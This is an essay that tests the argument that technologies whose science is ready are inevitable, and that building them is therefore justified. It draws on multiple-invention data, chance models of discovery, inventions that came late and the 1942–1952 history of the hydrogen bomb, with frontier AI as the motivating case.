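# Does scientific momentum justify developing a technology? The historical cases and frontier AI

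## The argument from scientific momentum, and what it must prove

Scientific momentum is the push that a field's own progress gives towards a technology. One solved problem suggests the next, the instruments already work, and people trained to use them are available. People cite this push to explain why a country or company built something, and often to excuse it. They have done so for hydrogen bombs, supersonic airliners and gene-edited human embryos. A prominent case in 2026 is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors.

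Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The science is ready: researchers know enough that building the technology has become a matter of effort and money.
2. When the science for a technology is ready, someone builds it, whatever anyone else decides.
3. So someone will build this technology, whatever anyone now decides. (This is the inevitability claim.)
4. If someone will build a technology in any case, we do no wrong by building it, and may even do right.
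5. So we may build it, or should. (This is the justification claim.)

A shorter version of the argument leaves out the prediction. On this version, we should build because the science is ready and good science deserves to be followed where it leads. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had something like this pull in mind when he called a hydrogen-bomb design "technically sweet". Refuting the prediction does not weaken this version, since a person who thinks that knowledge deserves to be used will think so whether or not a rival exists.

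### Two claims, two kinds of evidence

The inevitability claim is empirical, and historians can test it. They can check whether separate groups have repeatedly arrived at the same invention, whether past halts lasted, and who had the money and motive to continue when others stopped.

The words "whatever anyone now decides" make it a strong claim. Suppose an analyst predicts that a company will release a new product next year because its directors have voted for it and have the cash. That forecast depends on the directors' decision, so if it comes true, it does not show that the product would have been released even if they had voted against it. The timing also matters. "Someone will build it eventually" is nearly impossible to refute, because someone could always build it later, and it gives little help to a government choosing what to do in the next ten years. If the same technology arrives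 forty years later, from different builders and under different rules, its effects may be very different.

The justification claim needs evidence about what the technology would do to people, who would bear the harm, whether they agreed to it, and what else the money could buy. It also needs a moral argument about how to weigh these considerations. Evidence that many people invented the technology independently would not support the claim.

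Either claim can be true without the other. Someone will certainly commit fraud next year, but nobody thinks that makes fraud permissible. A cheap drug for a rare disease of poor countries might be clearly worth developing, yet no firm may ever develop it. People usually connect the two claims with the replacement argument, that refusing to build something is pointless because someone else will build it. That argument needs its own defence.

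The factual side is complicated because believing that a technology is inevitable can help to bring it about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) offers as an example the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was probably close and that extremely powerful bombs could follow. The warning helped to start the American bomb programme, which aimed to outrun Germany, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Fission was real physics, and belief alone could not have built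 the bomb. But the bomb's arrival in 1945 is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks, because fear of a rival partly caused what a determinist would attribute to the science.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technical development follows an internal logic and determines social change, from a weak form, in which society and technology influence each other but technical momentum has the greater effect.

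Both forms combine a claim about where technologies come from with a claim about what they do once they exist. The argument from momentum requires only the first. A person could think that societies choose their technologies quite freely but then have to organize their lives around them. That person would be a determinist about the effects of cars on suburbs, for example, and would still reject the inevitability claim. *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, treats momentum, determinism and the "technological imperative" as separate topics.

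The argument depends on the technology being inevitable, so it needs the strong form of the claim about origins. If technical momentum merely counts for more than other influences, a technology whose science is ready is likely to appear and hard to stop, but people could still decide to stop it.

Jedlička, a critic of determinism, grants that it draws attention to hard physical limits and helps to chart a technology's likely paths. Nobody can build what the science does not yet allow, so scientific readiness is necessary for developing a technology. The dispute is over whether it is also sufficient. The historian Alex Roland, whose *War and Technology* (2016) Jedlička summarises, says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People also make the inventions that open the door, and they are often paid to do so by those who want to go through. On this view,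 the science is ready partly because somebody commissioned it.

Most academic specialists side with Roland here. Technology and Society describes the dominant scholarly view as "social shaping", in which groups with different interests steer what engineers make, and contrasts it with the way nearly every influential American talks about AI. Its main example is an October 2025 video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, which treats AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Sanders thinks people can respond, but the remedies he proposes, including a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy, change society to fit the technology. The essay quotes Winner on the same habit of mind, the conviction that people "must scramble to catch up" with developments that are not open to deliberation.

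The scholars' agreement proves less than it might seem to, though. Studies of social shaping are good at showing that a technology could have had a different design or different owners. Showing that people could have left it unbuilt also requires cases in which they did.

### Push, pull and the weight of institutions

Students of innovation ask a similar question in economic terms. "Technology push" describes innovations that begin with new knowledge and are put to use later, while "demand pull" describes those that begin with a want that somebody pays researchers to satisfy. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave an example of each in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). The laser was an example of technology push, because physicists found the principle of optical amplification before it proved useful. The breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear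 fuel than it burns, was an example of demand pull. Once a country has decided that it wants one, its physicists must measure the neutron yields of the relevant isotopes, whether or not the measurements interest them.

Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, thought push was the normal course of things. In an essay reprinted alongside Weinberg's in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he argued that most science eventually proves useful, and that basic research will produce the greatest practical results if it isn't confined to areas of foreseen practical importance. Weinberg disagreed, and called technologies that arise unexpectedly from science "the exception, not the rule".

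Even if Waterman was right, this gives little support to the inevitability claim. Waterman's point was statistical and concerned science as a whole, and most results may find some use without any particular technology being bound to appear. Waterman also did not think that usefulness settled everything, and predicted in the same essay that some coming developments would be dangerous, that some would be extremely expensive, and that they would raise questions for society well beyond the natural sciences.

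Scientific push and social pull usually act together, and their proportions matter. Social pull is demand from people outside the field, who show that they want a technology by buying it, voting for it or deciding to spend public money on it. If a technology was developed mainly because of this demand, its completion is evidence that people tend to get the technologies they fund, and poor evidence for the power of scientific momentum.

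A third force, easily confused with the other two, is what the historian Thomas Hughes called "technological momentum". People can shape a technology fairly easily at first, but once it has factories, staff, suppliers, regulators and customers with settled habits, it begins to shape society. American cities are the usual example. East Coast cities mostly took form before the car, while West Coast cities grew up with it, which helps explain why Los Angeles is hard to cross on foot.

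Hughes's momentum comes from investment, jobs and institutions. Managers are reluctant to stop a project they have already spent money on, engineers have skills that suit one kind of machine, and agencies have budgets to defend. These pressures can keep a project going after its science has stalled or its customers have left. Scientific momentum comes from results, and a small field with hardly any institutions can have plenty of it. It can also outlast a decision to stop, because a parliament can cancel a programme and disperse its staff but cannot make researchers elsewhere forget what the programme found. So a good way to tell which kind of momentum was at work is to look at what happened after the money ran out. It was probably scientific if other groups picked up the work for its own sake, and institutional if the work ended.

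In practice the two are hard to separate, because institutions pay for science, and a field that appears to be driven by curiosity may be driven by funding. Waterman worried about this in the 1960s. Most federal support went to practical goals, so scientists had an incentive to choose research that a sponsoring agency thought important. He listed money, employers' ambitions and the hope of personal advancement among the things that now influenced scientists' choices.

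### Weinberg's criteria

Weinberg wrote *Criteria for Scientific Choice* because US government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. He expected that society would eventually have to choose between whole fields of science, and the paper sorts the possible grounds for choosing into two groups.

Internal criteria come from within a field and concern how well its people do the science. Weinberg's two are whether the field is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. His three external criteria come from outside the field and concern why anyone should pursue the science at all. Technological merit is the research's value to a practical end that people already consider worthwhile. Scientific merit is how much the field illuminates neighbouring fields. Social merit is its relevance to human welfare and values. Weinberg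 admitted that social merit was the most controversial criterion, since somebody has to say what those values are.

Readiness, the first premise of the argument from momentum, is an internal criterion. Weinberg thought it "not tenable" to decide on internal criteria alone, mainly because society does not owe even a good scientist support, any more than it owes support to an artist or a musician. Scientists may feel that pursuing science is the highest good, but the voters who pay for it may prefer to spend the money on houses. People within a field also cannot see some of the harm it does elsewhere. Weinberg suspected that generous grants for biological research were drawing able young people away from medicine when the country was short of doctors.

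The other reasons concern who does the judging. Only experts can tell whether a field is ripe, and the experts work in it. Weinberg observed that a panel of specialists invariably recommends more money, more people and more training for its own specialty, so that judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant are usually the same. Such a panel can say how to do the work well, but it has no basis for saying why anyone should do it. Journal review does not solve this problem, because referees tend to share the unstated assumptions of the authors they review. A field without outside criticism can also drift away from important problems. Weinberg quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's warning that a discipline far from its empirical source may develop "along the line of least resistance". A field with scientific momentum may therefore be moving fast mainly because the next problem was easy to reach.

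Weinberg's grades show that a field can do well on one group of criteria and badly on the other. High-energy physics, which studies the smallest particles by smashing them together, had excellent people, endless interesting problems and the means to attack them. Weinberg still rated it poorly because it seemed remote from the other sciences, had almost no direct use for human welfare and took up so many brilliant people. The behavioural sciences, by contrast, bore on every part of human life and had able workers, but Weinberg was not sure that those workers saw how to attack their most important problems. He rated molecular biology highly on all the criteria.

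Physicists objected when *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964) appeared in the magazine *Physics Today*, and Victor Weisskopf, then head of the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, replied publicly. In *Two Open Letters*, he and Weinberg agree on the external criteria but disagree about how well high-energy physics meets them. Weisskopf asked how the structure of the proton and neutron, the basis of all matter, could count as remote from the rest of science. He added that relativity also had little bearing on most laboratory work, yet would have justified even more spending than high-energy physics was getting. Weinberg answered that relativity had been cheap, and that the question was how fast to push one field relative to its competitors. Few other sciences, he argued, were waiting for results from particle accelerators the way all of physics and chemistry had been waiting for quantum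 mechanics in 1926.

Neither man was neutral. Weisskopf's laboratory depended on high-energy physics, and Weinberg admitted to a "passion" for nuclear energy before recommending strong support for it. The criteria did not make them agree, but they shifted the argument to the purpose of the research, which people outside the field could also debate. Forty years later, Bromley (2003), who had been science adviser to the first President Bush, still recommended the criteria in *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities?*

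Weinberg's criteria are limited here because he was ranking claims on a budget, and the worst outcome he considered was waste. If a technology would work perfectly and do great harm, the question before any ranking is whether anyone should build it, even if the money is available.

### "Can" and "ought"

Hasan Ozbekhan, a systems scientist and planner, came closer to that question. Moral philosophers have long held that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan reversed the principle in the title of his essay *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. System Development Corporation, a Californian company, issued the essay in 1967, and it appeared again in *Planning for diversity and choice* (1968), the record of an October 1966 planning conference. Ozbekhan complained that Western societies had come to view technology as triumphant, and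 so treated the ability to do something as a reason to do it. He proposed reversing the order of work, so that planners would settle their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them. This would free policy from "expediency" and let people think about "relevance" instead.

The numbered argument starts with the readiness of the science, while Ozbekhan's proposal puts it last. People decide what they want, and only then ask what they can do. In practice the order may never be that clean, since nobody in 1950 could have held a norm about the laser, and discoveries sometimes show people what they want. Still, a new possibility can raise a question about norms without answering it.

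Few people defend "can implies ought" when it is stated plainly. They are much more likely to say that they had no choice, or that a rival was close behind. We therefore need to examine the record of particular decisions to find out whether people went ahead because the technology was feasible, and five questions help us do so.

1. **How ready was the science?** The builders' own word is not enough, since insiders misjudge this in both directions. Weinberg recalls that the United States began a large programme on controlled fusion in 1952 because people thought it much closer than it was.
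2. **Who wanted the technology?** The answer may be the public, paying customers, an army, or hardly anyone outside the laboratory.
3. **Who decided?** Sometimes a legislature votes and sometimes a handful of officials settle the matter in secret. If nobody in particular decided, that is a point in the determinist's favour.
4. **What happened?** A technology may arrive, arrive and fail, or not arrive. Where people held back, it matters whether they refused for good or only waited.
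5. **What would probably have happened otherwise?** This is the counterfactual, and the inevitability claim stands or falls by it. Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect: how far along the rival programmes were, whether anyone else was working towards the same invention, and what other countries did after one of them stopped.

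## Inventions made more than once

If a technology appears whenever its science is ready, different people should often invent the same thing independently, and they often have. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection, and Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the 1930s. Sociologists call this multiple discovery, and the cases "multiples". These cases are the main historical evidence for the claim that technologies are inevitable.

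### The lists

In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued from discoveries made more than once, and one of his examples was heredity. In 1900 three scientists, working separately, announced the same laws of inheritance within a few weeks of each other. Kroeber concluded that the laws could have been discovered only then, and "infallibly must have been discovered then". But Gregor Mendel had already found them in 1865 by breeding peas, though his work had little impact at the time, as Simonton (2018) recounts in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*. So the discovery was possible 35 years before Kroeber's date.

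In their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* puts the count at 148. In most of these cases, the inventors made them within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Ogburn and Thomas compiled the list by looking for repeats, and thought they could have made it considerably longer.

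The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument furthest. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* credits him with 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) put the number on record in the thousands. He also pointed out that people had kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

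Merton's boldest claim was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery made only once, a "singleton", would usually have been made again if rivals had not dropped the problem when they heard it was solved. The historian John Hedley Brooke thinks one of Merton's more plausible arguments is that scientists care so much about being first, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were close. Merton also cited Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many findings unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries and could not have copied them from him.

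The Cavendish case is good evidence about his own discoveries, but the general claim is harder to test, because anyone who holds it can say that a discovery made only once would eventually have been made by someone else. Critics cited in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) object that the theory does not account for these single discoveries, and that some of the famous cases fit it much better than others.

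The lists also leave out discoveries made only once, so they show that people can arrive at the same idea separately but not how often they do. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Teams studying protein structures deposit finished work in a confidential database before they publish, and a study of the field found that more than one team had worked on 2.9% of proteins. The figure for US patents is much lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02% of the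 successful applications from the matching years.

The low rates are for typical discoveries, and people who say that a technology was bound to come usually have more important ones in mind. In the same protein data, structures that several teams solved drew 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for structures that only one team solved. Clancy concludes that researchers converge on problems that look important beforehand. Lists of famous multiples therefore overstate how often discoveries in general are repeated, but they may be a fair guide to how often this happens with discoveries that everybody can see coming.

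### Aluminium and the telephone

Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of making aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other's work. Both men dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passed an electric current through the liquid to separate out the metal. The essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses inventions made more than once to argue that advanced AI is bound to arrive, and gives this case as a leading example.

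The two inventions were alike even in their choice of solvent, largely because of chemistry. Aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000°C, so inventors who wanted to split it with an electric current needed a solvent that worked at a lower temperature. Water doesn't work because the current splits the water first. Molten cryolite works at around 1,000°C, and few other substances do. The process also needs a lot of electricity, which generators had only recently made affordable. The case is some of the best evidence a determinist could cite, because a second inventor is not surprising when many people share a goal and have so few ways to reach it.

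The telephone is a less clear case. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor meant to patent something he was still working on. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth. Bell's company and Western Union, which owned Gray's rights, then spent millions of dollars on a legal fight that ended in Bell's favour in 1879, as Potter recounts in a passage reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

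Bell's and Gray's designs shared a principle, but they were not as similar as Barnett and colleagues suggest in calling them almost identical. Both men wanted a current that rose and fell continuously with the sound of the voice, unlike a telegraph current, which went on and off. The main instrument in Bell's application produced that current with a moving piece of iron and an electromagnet. Gray's caveat described a wire dipping into a liquid, so that the speaker's voice changed the resistance of the circuit. Bell's application mentioned varying the resistance only in passing, and writers on the case still argue over whether Bell's side had learned what was in Gray's caveat. If it had, the two inventions were not fully independent.

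Whether this was one invention or two depends on how finely we describe it. "A device that sends speech by wire" had at least two inventors, while "a telephone with a liquid transmitter" may have had one. Coarser descriptions produce more multiples, and people who compile lists of them have no agreed rule for choosing the level of detail. The coarse description is often the right one for the inevitability claim, since people affected by the telephone may not care which transmitter it uses. They may care a good deal about the design of other technologies, where one version is much safer than another.

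Bell and Gray also had the same customers in mind. Both came to the telephone from trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies would have paid well for. Merton's theory allows for this. He wrote that discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators focus on the problem, which they may do because of social needs as well as the science. Simultaneous invention may therefore be evidence of demand.

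### How chance produces multiples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in which multiples appear even though no discovery is bound to happen. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within a field's reach and that its researchers make 1,000 successful finds. Each find is of one of these discoveries at random, and no researcher knows what the others are doing. Although there is an average of one find per discovery, some discoveries get two or three finds and others get none.

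The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent chance events, describes the spread. If μ is the mean number of finds per discovery, the probability that a particular discovery gets exactly k of them is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, the probability that nobody makes a given discovery is e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability that exactly one researcher or team makes it is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Of the 1,000 possible discoveries, researchers miss about 368, make 368 once and make 264 more than once.

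Researchers missed over a third of the discoveries within reach, but a historian who arrives later sees only the 632 that somebody made. Of these, 264 (42%) were made more than once, which looks to the historian like strong evidence that discoveries come when their time is ripe.

The result depends heavily on the mean:

| Mean finds per discovery | Missed | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries made | Pairs for every triple |
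|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% | 6 |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 3 |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% | 1 |

The last column makes it possible to estimate the mean, μ. A list of multiples leaves out discoveries made only once, and nobody can list the discoveries that were never made. But the formula implies that the number of triples divided by the number of pairs is μ/3. A researcher can therefore count the pairs and triples, work out μ, and then calculate the expected numbers of discoveries made once and never made.

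The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model on the historical lists in 1978. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries are not made, and that scientific and technical advance is therefore largely indeterminate. He also suspected that the lists leave out many multiples, especially those with only a few discoverers. If so, the true ratio of pairs to triples is higher than in the lists, so the distribution's mean is lower and even more discoveries are missed.

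The good fit does not establish how many discoveries were missed, though. Some chance models assume that researchers give up when they hear of each other's successes, and others assume that some discoveries are easier than others. These models can produce the same mix of pairs and triples as the simple one but imply a different number of discoveries that nobody made. The 37% therefore illustrates how multiples can mislead, and we shouldn't read it as an estimate of how many discoveries were actually missed.

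In 1979 Simonton used data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations of multiples: the spirit of the times, individual genius and chance. Chance did best, and the spirit of the times came second. He then combined all three, which seems right because the chance model assumes that the discoveries are already within reach. The state of knowledge helps to set the expected number of times a discovery is made, and chance accounts for the variation around that number. A determinist can accept all of this and reply that the expected number is high for the technology in question.

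The mean also depends on how many people try. Merton made this point in 1963, though people who cite him to argue that discoveries are inevitable tend to leave it out. He wrote that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders cut the number of researchers on a problem to one or very few, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

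Suppose that in the Poisson model each attempt has the same chance of success, and people make only a tenth as many attempts. If the mean was 1, it drops to 0.1, and the probability that nobody makes the discovery in the period rises from 37% to 90%. For a technology that the whole world is pursuing, with a mean of 10, the probability that everyone misses it stays below 1% if effort is halved, and rises only to 37% if effort is cut by nine-tenths. When there are many competitors, restraint therefore has a large effect in this model only if nearly all of them hold back.

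### Inventions that came late

Some inventions appeared long after they became possible. A weaver makes cloth by passing a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, back and forth between the lengthwise ones. For thousands of years weavers did this by hand, and a cloth wider than one person's reach needed two people. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle in England. It ran on small wheels along a track, and a single weaver could send it across by jerking a cord. It was made mostly of wood and string and required no science that an ancient weaver lacked, and nearly everyone needed cloth. The simple version of the argument from momentum implies that somebody should have built it long before.

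The wheel in the Americas is a different case, because people there had the idea but did not use it for transport. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts or wagons. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas, further south, had llamas but used them as pack animals.

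The lack of animals is a less complete explanation because people could have used handcarts. But a cart helps much less when a person has to push it, especially on steep or broken ground, so the choice may have been sensible. This is compatible with the view that economic incentives determine technology. It weakens the view that feasibility is enough for a technology to be developed, since the wheel was plainly feasible and people saw too little use for it or preferred what they had. We also can't know what they would have done with more time, because the Spanish conquest brought European wheels.

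Decades may commonly pass between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. The ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to an essay by Potter that (Roughly) Daily quotes. Several of the longest delays Potter found were in medicine, including those for the stethoscope, general anaesthetic and the hypodermic needle. Potter explains some of these delays in another extract in (Roughly) Daily. The needle probably had little use until there was something worth injecting, such as morphine, which chemists first obtained in 1804. General anaesthetic was very dangerous to develop. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while perfecting the dose.

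Critics of determinism have reason to be cautious about inventions that look overdue, such as the hypodermic needle, because these may have been missing an ingredient that is easy to overlook. The obstacle to the anaesthetic was instead that most people were unwilling to take the risk of experimenting, though they could have done so earlier.

### Delay or prevention

Defenders of inevitability can reply that the flying shuttle and the maser did arrive, and that wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico. Barnett and colleagues say that efforts to block a technology "will only delay the inevitable". The chance model gives them some support. If the mean number of times a discovery is made stays at 1 per period, the probability that nobody has made it falls from 37% after one period to 5% after three.

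Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, and it is if the defender never names a date. With a date, it becomes a claim about rates, which researchers can estimate. Clancy makes a rough estimate for scientific papers. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy thinks plausible for an important idea, it falls to 12%. Both calculations assume that the yearly chance stays the same, which Clancy is unsure about. It may rise as the knowledge around a gap fills in, or fall as the field moves on, in which case some delays would be permanent.

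Periods when scientists could not communicate are the nearest thing to an experiment on what determines the next discovery. After the First World War broke out, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international meetings between the two sides largely stopped. Clancy describes a study that compared the titles of scientific papers from both sides and found that they grew less alike with each year of the worst disruption. If the state of knowledge determined the next step, the titles should have stayed more alike, although the war must also have pushed each side towards its own problems.

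The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with the Soviet Union opened up, it turned out that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet bringing the two traditions together did not obviously transform mathematics as a whole, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results. Clancy suggests that if we lost our knowledge, we would rediscover the central ideas but not many of the less central ones.

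To tell whether a technology was delayed or prevented, we would want to know what people did in the meantime. If several groups kept trying and got steadily closer, it was probably only delayed. If nobody tried, or people had the invention but did not use it, we have little reason to think the technology would have developed with time alone. It also matters whether the technology was later developed independently or arrived from elsewhere. The Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so its arrival does not show that the Aztecs would have developed it.

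### From an idea to a technology

A well-documented case of multiple invention shows that an idea was within reach of several people at about the same time. This is good evidence that no single inventor was irreplaceable, and it means that persuading one laboratory to keep quiet about an idea will often fail to suppress it.

Repeated invention is much weaker evidence that people will pay for a technology, build it on a large scale or use it. Mendel's laws were available for 35 years before biologists took them up, and Mesoamericans used wheels only on toys. The telephone became an industry partly because the companies backing it thought the rights were worth millions of dollars in legal fees.

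The lists are also biased towards ideas that were cheap to try. Hall and Héroult each needed a crucible, some chemicals and a source of current, so many people could have invented their process, and none of them needed a government's permission. When the first working version costs as much as a national weapons programme, only a few states can be the second inventor, and each has to decide to spend the money.

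## The hydrogen bomb, 1942–1952

The hydrogen bomb was one of these expensive inventions. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). A hydrogen bomb, which American physicists called the Super, uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei join together (fusion), mainly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. By early 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union had tested a fission bomb, which the hydrogen bomb needed as its trigger. Deuterium was cheap and the weapon had no natural size limit, so a designer could add as much deuterium as a plane or ship could carry.

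The order of events makes it hard to see the Super as a plain example of scientists building something because they could, even though Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" suggests that it was one.

### A slow start

Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi, both émigré physicists from Europe, discussed the idea of a fusion bomb over lunch in early 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Galison and Bernstein (1989), who trace the project through government and private archives in *In Any Light*, find that it was popular at first. That summer Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley, who expected the atomic bomb to be fairly simple to build and found the fusion weapon, known as the Super, more interesting. The atomic bomb proved much harder than expected, so Oppenheimer gave the Super a low priority at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory. By February 1944 the theorists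 also feared that deuterium would lose heat too fast to ignite, which gave them another reason to wait. Adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would help, but it was extremely difficult to produce. Teller still spent most of the last year of the war on the Super, and Galison and Bernstein found no sign that any scientist at Los Alamos objected to it on moral grounds.

In June 1945 a panel of four leading physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, recommended work on fusion weapons. In September, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the same four advised against it. Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win it through the human disaster such a bomb would cause. They had not become more pessimistic about the technology, since in August they had called its prospects quite favourable.

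Teller disagreed with them. He wrote to Fermi on October 31, 1945, "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it." In his view, people could only delay the bomb by some years. He thought the United States could build one in five years, and that international control would be more stable if everyone knew how dangerous unchecked competition could become.

This is nearly the inevitability claim, but Teller said it held only if the bomb was possible, which nobody could then check. He also granted that people could delay the bomb, and a delay of some years could greatly help governments trying to negotiate a treaty.

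Physicists did very little work on the Super over the next four years. The United States failed to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union on the control of atomic energy. In February 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, approved further steps towards the Super. Fermi, who had changed his mind, was among those who urged it to do so. But by Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949: one for eight months, one for a month and Teller for about two months. They had two or three helpers, who did calculations for a year. In August 1949, when Teller listed subjects for a weapons meeting at Los Alamos, he put the Super last.

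Hardly anyone worked on the hydrogen bomb, even though the problem was interesting and physicists had a working laboratory and official permission. A believer in scientific momentum can fairly attribute this to Los Alamos being short of staff and having more urgent work on fission bombs. If so, the momentum was too weak to overcome an ordinary staff shortage.

### The committee's report

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August. Physicists had predicted such a test within about five years of Hiroshima, but it still shocked officials. Several people decided that the Super was the right response, including Teller, Lawrence, Lawrence's Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez, the Atomic Energy Commissioner Lewis Strauss, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.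 Strauss wanted an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. President Truman had probably never had to consider the Super before that autumn.

The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington at the end of October; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. In its report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member present was willing to endorse a high-priority programme.

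Some of their reasons were technical. No experiment short of a full explosion could show whether a design worked, and it might take many explosions to find one that did. The members also could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. The area destroyed grows roughly as the two-thirds power of a bomb's energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, worked through the costs in December. One Super would use fissile material that could make four atomic bombs, and its tritium would take up reactor time that could produce four more, so building it would mean giving up eight atomic bombs. About thirty atomic bombs could do as much damage as one Super to any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge reckoned that the Super would destroy only two or three times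 as much area per dollar.

But the members based their advice on how the Super would be used, not on these doubts. A small Super could not compete with fission bombs, so the only reason to build one was to have a much larger bomb, which would be useful mainly against cities. The committee wrote that using it would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. Oppenheimer later testified that the members had objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they thought it impossible to make (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

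All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, and all thought it wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make. Six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the country to renounce the Super unconditionally. In their annex to the report, they wrote that the bomb's dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that "a super bomb should never be produced". They hoped that by holding back, the United States could set an example and place some limits on the totality of war.

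Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger language in their own annex but asked for a weaker commitment. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors, because nobody could get far with the weapon without testing it, and other countries would probably detect a test.

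Both groups denied that the United States would need a Super even if the Soviet Union built one. The majority thought it by no means certain that the Russians would succeed within ten years, but conceded that they might. It argued that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that if they ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi also thought the atomic stockpile was enough.

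The committee opposed the Super but not all fusion research. In the same report it strongly favoured work on the "booster", a fission bomb in which a small amount of fusion fuel strengthens the explosion, provided that tests planned for 1951 went well. It also asked for new reactors, partly to make tritium for boosters, and wanted the Commission's contractors to understand that the reactors were not a step towards the Super. The members were willing to let the physics advance and to use it in weapons, but they refused one application. Their position is a counterexample to the idea that people must either accept everything a science leads to or stop the science.

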